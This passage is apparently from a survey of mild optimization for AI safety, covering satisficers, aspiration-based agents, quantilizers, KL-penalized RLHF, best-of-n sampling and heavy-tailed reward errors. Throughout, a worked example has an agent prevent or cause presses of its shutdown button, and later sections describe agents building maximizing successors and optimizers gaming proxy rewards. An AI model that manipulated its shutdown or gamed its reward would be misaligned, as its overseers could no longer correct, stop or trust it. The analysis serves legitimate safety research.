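A satisficer could also create a maximizer without changing itself. Another commenter thought the usual danger would be a satisficer that builds a maximizing helper to gather resources and leaves it running after the satisficer has what it needs. In the button example, handing control to a maximizer is worth 8.6, because the maximizer would prevent the press. That value meets both thresholds in the table.

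One could try to make the satisficer care about staying above its threshold in future, which might deter it from creating risky successors. But according to a reply in the discussion under Armstrong's post, an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold can blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reaches the threshold, since its estimate will never fall without new information.

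### Capping the utility function

A satisficer with a threshold on expected utility also accepts some absurd gambles. As a commenter noted, a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10, so Armstrong's satisficer would be content with it. Capping the utility function at 9 solves this problem, because the gamble's expected utility is then almost zero, while that of nine guaranteed paperclips is 9.

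However, an agent with a capped utility function is still a maximizer. If it assigns a 99% probability to having nine paperclips and 1% to having none, its expected utility is 8.91. Checking again might raise its confidence to 99.9% and its expected utility to 8.991, so it checks again. More sensors, guards or spare paperclips could always reduce its remaining doubt. It has no reason to stop unless checking uses up something it values.

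A cap can make the shutdown problem worse. Suppose that in the button example, the payoffs of 10 and 9 are certain if the button stays unpressed, and the programmers cap the task's utility at 8. Both payoffs now count as 8, so the agent no longer loses anything by manipulating the button, and the range of safe shutdown payoffs shrinks to the single value 8. Even with that payoff, a small chance of failing at the task would make the agent prefer to cause a press.

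Designers could combine a cap on utility with a threshold for accepting policies. *Soft optimizer*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, considers an agent that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, and accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This agent doesn't have to make a pink car more likely than that, but it still may, because a policy with a 0.99999999 chance of a pink car also meets the threshold. Replacing itself with a maximizer probably does too.

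### Aiming for a range

The most developed answer to these problems replaces the floor with a target that the agent can overshoot. It comes from SatisfIA, a project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Its agents have "aspirations", which are constraints on what should happen. For example, an agent told to buy about 21 apples fails if it buys 500.

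In the simplest version, the agent has one target, the expected total of some quantity such as apples bought. A crude way to hit it is to work out the highest and lowest expected totals the agent could achieve, then randomly pick either the maximizing or the minimizing policy, with the odds set so that the expected total equals the target. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) illustrates the danger of this method with an agent told to restore the pre-industrial global mean temperature, which might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

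The project's own algorithm looks for intermediate actions. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. For each available action, it calculates the range of expected totals still possible after that action. The action's own target is the point in this range closest to the agent's current target.
2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current target, and one whose target is at or above it.
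3. It chooses between the two at random. If their targets are E₋ and E₊ and the current target is E, it takes the higher one with probability (E − E₋)/(E₊ − E₋). If all three are equal, any probability will do.
4. It acts, sees what happens, and sets its new target at the same relative position in the new range of possible totals.

Suppose the agent wants 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, where it must buy three or six apples, take the bus, which gets there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. On average, walking yields between 3 and 6 apples, the bus between 2 and 4, and staying at home none. If the agent's two candidates are walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples. If they are the bus and staying at home, it takes the bus for certain, because 2.5 lies within the bus's range. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2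 to 4, the new target if the bus arrives in time is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. The agent then buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. The average is 2.5 apples with either pair of candidates.

The project proves that the expected total equals the target exactly if the agent's model of the world gives the right probabilities, the task ends after finitely many steps without returning to an earlier state, and the target is achievable at the start. The proof works backwards from the last step. The random choice keeps the average on target, and so does the rescaling, because it is linear.

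*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once. The target becomes a convex set, such as any mix of ten apples and oranges costing at most one euro each. With *d* quantities, the agent calculates the results of *d* + 1 reference policies and uses them as the corners of a region it knows it can reach. At each step it picks one candidate action freely and *d* + 1 others to counterbalance it, then gives the freely picked action as much probability as the target allows. The computation per step grows only polynomially with *d*.

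### What the guarantee leaves open

Aiming for a range does help with the button. If the target is an expected utility between 7 and 8, the default action meets it at 7.5, while preventing the press overshoots it at 8.6. An agent that must choose one of the three actions outright would leave the button alone.

But the algorithm can mix actions. Suppose the target is exactly 7.5 and each action has the fixed value in the table. If either candidate in step 2 is the default, the agent always takes the default. If the candidates are Prevent and Cause, the agent prevents the press with probability 0.66 and causes it with probability 0.34. The average value is 7.5, as the theorem guarantees, but the agent manipulates its button whichever of the two actions it takes.

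Adding a second constraint, that the chance of a button press should stay at 0.5, doesn't rule out manipulation. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between Prevent and Cause has an expected utility of 7 and a chance of a press of exactly 0.5, so it satisfies both constraints if the first requires an expected utility from 7 to 8. Limiting the probability of manipulation would work, and Dima and colleagues show how to encode limits on undesirable events. But the designers would then have to define manipulation well enough to cover decoy buttons and misled programmers, the same problem Thornley raised about training an aversion to manipulation.

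Safety therefore depends mostly on the choice of candidates in step 2. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria. One is closeness to a default policy, perhaps learned by observing people, which helps with the button if that policy leaves buttons alone. Another is low "disordering potential". This potential is the largest Shannon entropy, or unpredictability, that the agent could give the future if it tried. A running machine can cause more disorder than one that is off, so this criterion counts against preventing a press, but it also favours causing a press over leaving the button alone.

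They also advise against choosing whichever action scores best on such criteria, since that would bring back optimization of an imperfect measure. Instead, the agent would draw each candidate at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−β Σ α_j g_j(*a*)),

where the g_j are penalties, the α_j are their weights and β sets how much the penalties matter. Dima and colleagues regard randomness as a safeguard in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That seems right for harms that take precision, such as a carefully designed weapon. It is less reassuring if there are a thousand ways to interfere with a button and one way to leave it alone. Each way of interfering would then have to be at most a thousandth as likely as leaving it alone for the agent to draw the safe candidate even half the time.

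*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) adopts the working hypothesis that programmers must hard-code the agent's decision rule and keep it separate from the learned model of the world. This excludes a single large neural network trained to act, because its decision rule would emerge from training. Preliminary experiments with one quantity by Dima and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could supply the reference policies, but programmers would still fix the rule that combines them by hand.

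Armstrong's objection still partly applies. A commenter on his post had already suggested an agent that gets a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Both this agent and an aspiration-based agent have good reason not to become paperclip maximizers, because a maximizer would overshoot the range. But an aspiration-based agent could still build a machine that maximizes the probability of landing inside the range, and that machine would have the same reasons as the capped agent to keep checking and to guard its work against interference. The SatisfIA project acknowledges in a footnote that its agents might cause others to maximize, but leaves a rule against this outside its scope.

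## Quantilizers that sample from a trusted distribution

A satisficer's threshold determines which options are good enough, but not which of them it takes. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that makes this choice by sampling from the best fraction *q* of a base distribution its designers trust. This distribution might describe, for example, how likely a person would be to take each action.

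A quantilizer is a compromise between a person and a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Human traders very rarely crash the market. A quantilizer that samples from the better human trades might crash it more often than they do, but Taylor proved a limit on how much more often.

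### The rule and its bound

A quantilizer chooses in four steps:

1. It takes the base distribution D, which gives each action *a* a probability D(*a*).
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It works down from the top, collecting actions until their total probability under D reaches *q*. If the last action would take the total past *q*, only part of its probability counts.
4. It picks one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the probability that counted.

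Suppose couriers can take four routes. They take the fastest 4% of the time, the second fastest 10%, the third 36% and the slowest 50%. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 samples from the fastest 10% of the couriers' choices. The fastest route makes up 4 percentage points of that 10% and the second fastest makes up the other 6, so the quantilizer takes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. With *q* = 1 it would choose each route as often as the couriers do, and with *q* at or below 0.04 it would always take the fastest.

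An action whose probability counts in full becomes exactly 1/*q* times as likely as before. The last action collected becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely, and the quantilizer never takes the rest. If Q(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes *a*, then for every action

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*.

Now suppose that each action has a cost C(*a*), never negative, that the designers left out of the utility function. Multiplying both sides by C(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

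E_Q[C] ≤ E_D[C]/*q*.

The expected cost of a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 is thus at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with *q* = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The designers need to be confident that the cost is small on average when people act, but they don't need to know what it is or which actions incur it.

The bound requires the cost to be non-negative. If some actions had hidden benefits, these could cancel out the hidden harms in the base distribution and bring its average cost to zero. The quantilizer might then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones, so its expected cost could be positive even though ten times the base distribution's average is zero.

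### The button example

With a shutdown payoff of 5, as before, leaving the button alone is worth 7.5 and preventing the press is worth 8.6. Suppose people doing this job prevent the press 1 time in 1,000 and otherwise leave the button alone. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 samples from the top 10% of this distribution. Preventing the press ranks first, so all of its 0.001 probability falls within that 10%, and the agent prevents the press with probability 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. A maximizer or a satisficer with a threshold of 8 would prevent it every time.

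The limit of 1 in 100 doesn't depend on the payoffs. If preventing the press were worth a million, the quantilizer would still do it 1 time in 100. The quantilizer ranks actions as a maximizer does, and it prefers to prevent the press. It escapes the shutdown theorem's conclusion because it doesn't reliably take the option it prefers.

As *q* shrinks, the agent becomes more likely to prevent the press. At *q* = 0.001 it always does, because the best fraction contains only actions that prevent it. A large *q* limits the gain in expected utility. With *q* = 0.1, quantilizing raises expected utility in this example only from about 7.50 to 7.51, because people almost always do the same thing. The gain would be larger on a task that some people do much better than others.

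### The best agent for an unknown cost

Taylor also proved that no other strategy improves on the quantilizer in one respect. Suppose the designers know only that the average cost under the base distribution is at most *k*. An agent using another strategy makes some actions more likely than people do and others less likely. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor, *r*, and the expected cost is *rk*.

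An agent that must keep its worst-case expected cost to *k*/*q* therefore can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility within this limit by giving the best action its maximum allowed probability, then the next best, until the total reaches 1.

Under the assumptions of Taylor's theorem, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.09 is better than cutting off the suspicious top of the ranking and sampling from, say, the 90th to the 99th percentile. Both methods sample from 9% of the base distribution, making each remaining action about 11 times as likely, so they have the same limit on cost, but the quantilizer gets more utility. Always taking the action at the 99th percentile is worse still, because a single action that people hardly ever take would become certain. Cutting off the top makes sense only if the designers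 have reason to think the hidden costs are concentrated there, which the theorem doesn't assume.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes a similar point about agents that maximize a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behaviour. Such an agent can settle on one action. If actions form a continuum, people take any particular one with probability zero, so its hidden cost can be arbitrarily large without affecting the average cost of human behaviour.

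### The choice of base distribution

All of this assumes a trustworthy base distribution. There is an argument that a uniform distribution over strategies, which may look neutral, makes the quantilizer nearly a maximizer. Suppose a strategy is a long string of bits that the agent runs as a program, ignoring any bits after the program ends. An *n*-bit program then accounts for about 2^−*n* of all strings. If *q* = 2^−*n*, every strategy in the best fraction *q* must do at least as well as the best *n*-bit program.

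The argument also works in the other direction. A short program can generate a fixed list of random-looking strategies. If the list is a few times 2^*n* strategies long, it will almost certainly include one from the best fraction 2^−*n*, and specifying that strategy's position takes about *n* bits. So a quantilizer with *q* = 2^−*n* performs about as well as a perfect maximizer that can output only slightly more than *n* bits.

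A maximizer with such a short output may still be dangerous. Nearly all random strategies are useless (a humanoid robot that sends random commands to its motors will just twitch on the floor), so *q* has to be extremely small before the agent does anything worthwhile. At that point, the best fraction of strategies may well contain short programs that disable the button or start a maximizer on another computer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also covers quantilizers with a uniform base.

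The usual reply is that the base should be human behaviour. Suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.25 that samples from their attempts will nearly always succeed, and no attempt becomes more than four times as likely. In a sense this is still a maximizer with a short output, since picking the best quarter takes two bits. However, the two bits select among things that people might have done anyway. (Developers limit a related quantity, the KL divergence, when they train language models to stay near a reference model.)

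A human base distribution also resolves the worry that a clever agent could invent thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. The risk depends on the total probability of all the variations under that distribution, whereas a uniform base would count each variation separately.

A uniform base distribution can still work if it is over a suitable set, such as the states of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe false rewards in a few corrupt states. Its quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks uniformly among the states with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt and high rewards are common enough, the right δ keeps the agent within about 0.06 of the best possible reward, on a scale from 0 to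 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward may end up in a corrupt state and get almost no true reward.

Everitt and colleagues warn against sampling from high-reward policies instead. Many of these policies may lead to the same corrupt state, so one chosen at random would probably lead there.

They also tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles. In one layout, a single good tile was worth 0.9 and a corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. A standard reinforcement learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, and its true reward averaged 0.009. The quantilizing agent averaged 0.378 with δ = 0.2, though results varied widely between runs. It averaged only 0.049 with δ = 0.8, the value that the theorem recommends. The theorem assumes at least five tiles worth 0.8 or more, but this layout had only one.

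Using human behaviour as the base also has difficulties. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their environment, raises the questions of where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their average error. The most important harms are rare, so they are hard to measure. If a designer watches people take 1,000 actions and nobody interferes with the button, the true rate of interference could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 might then interfere 3 times in 100.

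A learned model of human behaviour may not help much. A very accurate model may put nearly all its probability on one action, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. If the model is inaccurate, much of the variety in its predictions comes from its own errors, and the quantilizer may select the errors that score best. One suggestion is to vary the circumstances slightly, for instance by changing the order of the options or the temperature of the room, and to record what the person would do in each case. This seems fine for most decisions, but not for those that should depend on the circumstance being varied, as the choice to wear a jacket depends on temperature.

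A quantilizer with a human base can't reliably do things that people almost never do while staying close to ordinary human behaviour. If only one person in a million would think of the right experiment for curing a disease, *q* has to be around one in a million for the agent to run it reliably. The agent could then do a million times as much hidden harm as ordinary human behaviour does.

### One choice or many

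Taylor's bound applies to a single choice, but most tasks require many. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses a complete policy once, any sequence of actions is at most 10 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it instead chooses separately at every step, the factors multiply, so a ten-step sequence can become 10^10 (10 billion) times as likely.

Suppose that disabling the button takes ten successive actions, and that people take the required action one time in ten at each stage. No single action would then look strange to someone watching, but people would complete the whole plan only once in 10 billion attempts. If each required action ranks highest at its stage, a quantilizer that samples afresh from the top 10% of actions each time takes it with probability 0.1/0.1 = 1, and so is certain to disable the button. A quantilizer that chose a whole policy at once would disable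 it at most once in a billion attempts.

Choosing a whole policy is safer but gives up much of the benefit. If an agent has ten independent jobs with normally distributed scores, picking from the best tenth of complete policies improves the total score by only about a third as much as picking from the best tenth on each job. The extra caution is unnecessary for such jobs, because hidden costs that add up across jobs rise at most tenfold in total even if the agent quantilizes each job separately. But a designer may not know whether the jobs are independent. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

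Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to problems in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state *s* has a known reward R(*s*) and an unknown, non-negative penalty. Let Z_π(*s*) be the share of its time that a policy π spends in state *s*, with later time counting for less. The designers trust a reference policy σ to keep the average penalty at or below 1. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst case for its average reward minus η times its average penalty, where η sets how much the penalty matters. Kosoy proved that this is the same as maximizing

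E_{Z_π}[R] − η · max_s Z_π(*s*)/Z_σ(*s*).

The reasoning resembles Taylor's. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose share of the agent's time has grown by the largest factor. This factor is measured over the entire run, so it reflects large deviations that build up from small ones.

For example, suppose time with a working button is worth 7.5, time with a disabled button is worth 8.6, and the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time with the button disabled. A policy that always kept the button disabled would gain about 1.1 in reward, but its largest factor would rise from 1 to 1,000. The agent will disable the button more often than the reference policy only if η is below 0.0011.

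Kosoy also proved that if the future is discounted by a constant factor per step, the best policy needs to consider only the current state, although it may have to randomize. An algorithm can approximate this policy in polynomial time, and Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, showed that an algorithm can also find it exactly in polynomial time. So quantilizing over many steps isn't fundamentally harder than maximizing. But the agent has to know how its actions change the state, and the penalty depends only on which states it visits, so if the harm lies in how the agent reached a state, for instance by misleading the programmers, the description of the state must record that.

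### Quantilizing, imitating and optimizing

A quantilizer is worth building only if it does better than simple imitation. Carey compares quantilization, imitation and optimization when the agent has a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for what the designers want. True performance is the proxy score plus a hidden reward, which is negative when the proxy misses a harm and positive when it misses a benefit. Carey assumes that the hidden reward averages at least −*k* under human demonstrations. The teacher may therefore leave something out of the proxy, but must then mostly get it right when demonstrating the task.

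Suppose the average human action has a proxy score of 5, the best tenth average 8, and the best possible action, which people never take, scores 10. Let *k* be 0.2. The performance that each method can guarantee depends on what the hidden reward could be:

| Hidden reward | Optimizing | Quantilizing, *q* = 0.1 | Imitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses unlimited, no gains | none | 6 | 4.8 |
| Losses of at most 4, gains unlimited | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |
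| Losses and gains unlimited | none | none | 4.8 |

In the first row, the quantilizer's hidden loss is at most 0.2/0.1 = 2, which leaves 8 − 2 = 6. This beats imitation when *k* is below one third. In the second row, large hidden gains on the actions that the quantilizer drops could offset losses of 4 on everything it keeps, so it guarantees only 8 − 4 = 4. Carey proves that in this case the best guarantee always comes from either optimizing or imitating. If neither losses nor gains have a limit, only an exact imitator has any guarantee.

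Small hidden gains are enough to spoil the result in the first row. If the hidden reward can be as high as *c*, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further (1 − *q*)*c*/*q*. With *c* = 1, it drops by 9 points, from 6 to −3. This seems a serious limitation, because people do many useful things in their jobs that nobody thinks to write down. A narrow task with a nearly complete proxy may come close to the first row, but the third seems more realistic for a general-purpose agent.

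Carey tested the three methods on a simulated car in a valley, a one-legged hopping robot and a pinball game. The car's proxy was how far right it was, but the designer wanted it to finish quickly. The robot's proxy was how far it leaned forward, but the designer wanted it to stay up and travel far. The pinball proxy was the game's own score, but the designer wanted the player to score without trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, and trained optimizers by reinforcement learning.

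The optimizers gamed the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers had better true performance than the optimizers in every task. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, while larger values of *q* made little difference. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators.

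The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so it didn't predict where quantilizing would help. Carey points out that the quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations, so they could only approximate the ideal distribution. In the hopping task, the top 1% was about 38 of 3,835 demonstrations. It may also matter that forward lean correlated with good performance among the human demonstrations, so selecting for it picked out better ones.

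More recent evidence comes from best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model generates *N* candidates and a scoring model picks the one it scores highest. This obeys the same bound as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N*, since the chance that a given output appears among the candidates is at most *N* times its base probability. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which the true reward rises as selection gets stronger, then falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal when an agent optimizes it hard.

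*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. As *N* grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores. As a remedy, the paper tested spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates, with *N* = 75. Without any selection, the rate of safe task completion was 43.8%. The better settings raised it by 8 or 9 percentage points, but spreading the choice too widely lost most of the gain.

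*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this trade-off. A capable enough maximizer of a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. Under certain conditions, though, a tightly enough constrained agent can use the same proxy to do better than people do now. So some intermediate strength of optimization can be worthwhile, but it is hard to find. *Embedded Agency* cautions that a designer who increases the risk may see performance improve until the system fails, possibly without warning.

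### Building successors

Becoming or building a maximizer is an easy way to satisfice, but MIRI argues that it need not be an easy way to quantilize. If people would hand control to a maximizer once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do so at most once in 1,000 times, however high the maximizer would score. A satisficer has no comparable protection, because whether an action meets its threshold doesn't depend on how unusual the action is.

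*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. The base distribution makes unusual successors unlikely, but it doesn't favour ones that quantilize. For example, if a quantilizer does the work of machine-learning engineers, its base distribution will be full of ordinary actions that train new systems to maximize a reward, so it can build maximizers as part of its job.

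Taylor's bound still holds in that case, because the cost of each action includes the cost of whatever a successor does later. The quantilizer's expected cost is still at most 1/*q* times the engineers'. But if the engineers have a 1% chance of building something catastrophic, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may have a 10% chance.

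## Trained policies held close to a reference policy

Language-model developers use a method related to quantilization but less strict. They first train a model to predict text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning to increase a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on people's judgements of outputs. This reward model is a proxy and is most reliable on outputs similar to the ones people have judged. The penalty should keep the policy producing such outputs.

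### The objective and its solution

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the objective as choosing a policy π to maximize

E_π[*r*(*y*)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)).

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for output *y*, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets how heavily divergence from it is penalized. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, weighted by how often the new policy produces each output. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

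The best policy has a simple form:

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is an exponential tilt of the reference policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

In the button example, people prevent the press 1 time in 1,000, and preventing it is worth 1.1 more than leaving the button alone. The tilt multiplies the odds of prevention by e^(1.1/β). With β = 1, the agent prevents the press about 3 times in 1,000, and with β = 0.1, about 98% of the time. If prevention were worth a million, the agent would almost certainly prevent the press at either setting, while the quantilizer would still do so at most 1 time in 100.

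The tilted policy violates the independence axiom, so it is not an expected utility maximizer. Under that axiom, a random mixture of two actions can't be better than both. But with β = 1, the tilted mixture scores higher (7.502) than always leaving the button alone (7.499) or always preventing the press (1.7). The agent still favours the actions a maximizer would favour, and it approaches a maximizer as β shrinks.

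### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar effect without further training and, like a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, makes no output more than *n* times as likely. Let F(*y*) be the chance that a reference output scores no higher than *y*, and F⁻(*y*) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Beirami and colleagues show that, if no two outputs have the same reward, best-of-*n* produces *y* with probability

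F(*y*)^*n* − F⁻(*y*)^*n*.

In the button example, best-of-10 prevents the press with probability 1 − 0.999^10, or just under 1%.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the reference model is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Researchers had often treated this bound as the exact value. If the reference model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large *n* is.

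*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects the two methods by sampling at random from the *n* candidates, favouring those with higher rewards. The resulting distribution approaches the exponential tilt as *n* grows. Because the output is always one of *n* reference samples, a designer can approximate the tilt and keep a hard cap on every probability ratio.

### What 0.15 nats can buy

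A limit on KL divergence alone provides no such cap. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster with probability *p* = 10^−9, and a new policy causes it with probability *a* = 0.01 but otherwise behaves in the same way. The divergence is

*a* log(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*))
= 0.01 × log(10^7) + 0.99 × log(0.99)
≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

The disaster has become ten million times as likely, but its log-ratio is only about 16 and has a weight of 1 in 100, so it adds only about 0.16 nats to the KL divergence. Best-of-2 sampling can diverge from the reference policy by more than that, up to 0.19 nats, but can only raise the probability of the disaster to 2 in a billion. A policy allowed 10 nats of divergence could cause the disaster about half the time.

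The exponential tilt makes the disaster this likely only if its reward is about 16β higher than that of ordinary outputs. A KL limit therefore protects people only if the reward model makes no error that large on very rare outputs, where it has had the least training.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when such errors make the penalty completely ineffective. They split the proxy reward into true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−*ct*). Their first theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

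For example, suppose that under the reference policy the reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, for *t* of at least 1. Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of 10^−9. Raising that to 0.01 adds about 15 to the average reward and gives the same divergence from the reference as before, 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10^−18 to 10^−5 also adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Still rarer outputs give the same gain with even less divergence.

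Shifting a little probability to the highest-reward outcomes gains little when the reward has a light tail. If the reward exceeds *t* with probability e^(−*t*), raising the probability of the top billionth of outcomes to 0.01 adds only about 0.2 to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in the light-tailed case, limiting the divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. So if true value is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward with almost no gain in true value.

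The result also holds without KL divergence, when outputs are selected because their reward exceeds a threshold, as in a quantilizer. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a tiny *q* would then take the risks that its 1/*q* bound allows and get no benefit.

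Kwa and colleagues prove that bad low-divergence policies exist, but they don't prove that training will find them. Designers can rule out this failure by bounding the reward, for example by clipping it, but clipping can introduce its own errors. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to keep a loss from growing past the clipping threshold.

### Are the errors heavy-tailed in practice?

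The available measurements mostly suggest that reward model scores are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. Scores from a smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, also looked approximately normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify.

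Random samples provide little information about extreme outputs, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable under the reference policy that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. A policy exploiting the reward model this way would gain little reward for that much divergence, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

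If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough can raise true value to any level. But in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), optimizing an imperfect reward model eventually reduced performance as measured by a better one, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-*n* sampling. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true value.

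A version of their example shows how dependence can matter. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exact except on ordinary outputs, those with true values between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4. Nearly all the highest-scoring outputs are then ordinary ones that the model has overrated. However strongly the agent selects for high scores, the average true value of its outputs never rises above 1, even though every distribution involved is light-tailed.

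Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze dependence more generally. If the goal and the error are jointly Gaussian and the goal has the larger variance, selecting for a higher proxy keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the selected cases. Their summary, that dependence makes no difference when both tails are light, is too broad, because the previous example has light tails but isn't jointly Gaussian.

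They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mainly when the goal's value is low. In one version, the goal's value averages 1 before selection, but selecting for a proxy value above 100 lowers that average to about 1/10,000, which is worse than not optimizing at all. Light tails are therefore encouraging, but the developer also needs to know how the errors depend on the goal's value.

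### Limiting larger ratios

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

D_α(π‖π_ref) = log(Σ π(*y*)^α · π_ref(*y*)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence. Higher orders give large ratios more weight, and at infinite order the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio. For the policy that raises the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the divergence is 0.15 nats at order 1, 11.5 at order 2 and 16.1 at infinite order. A quantilizer keeps the infinite-order divergence at or below log(1/*q*), so Rényi limits of intermediate order fall between KL limits and quantilizers.

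Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the average reward finite for a family of heavy-tailed rewards, and that the reward from best-of-*n* grows only as a power of log *n*. Their experiments included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model through its input tokens. In these experiments, higher Rényi orders reduced extreme rewards and kept the proxy closer to a better reward measure than KL did. For KL limits, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for imperfect models with light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

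A bounded reward also caps the exponential tilt. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, the tilt can make no output more than e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, this cap is about 7.4, roughly the same as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.135. With β = 0.05, it is about 485 million. The protection disappears if developers keep lowering β to reach a target divergence, because the cap rises as β falls.

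### When the reference is an imitation

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is trustworthy, but in practice it is a model that learned to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose the programmers never cut the wire to the button, but an imitator trained on their behaviour gives cutting it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it can't rule it out. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the programmers.

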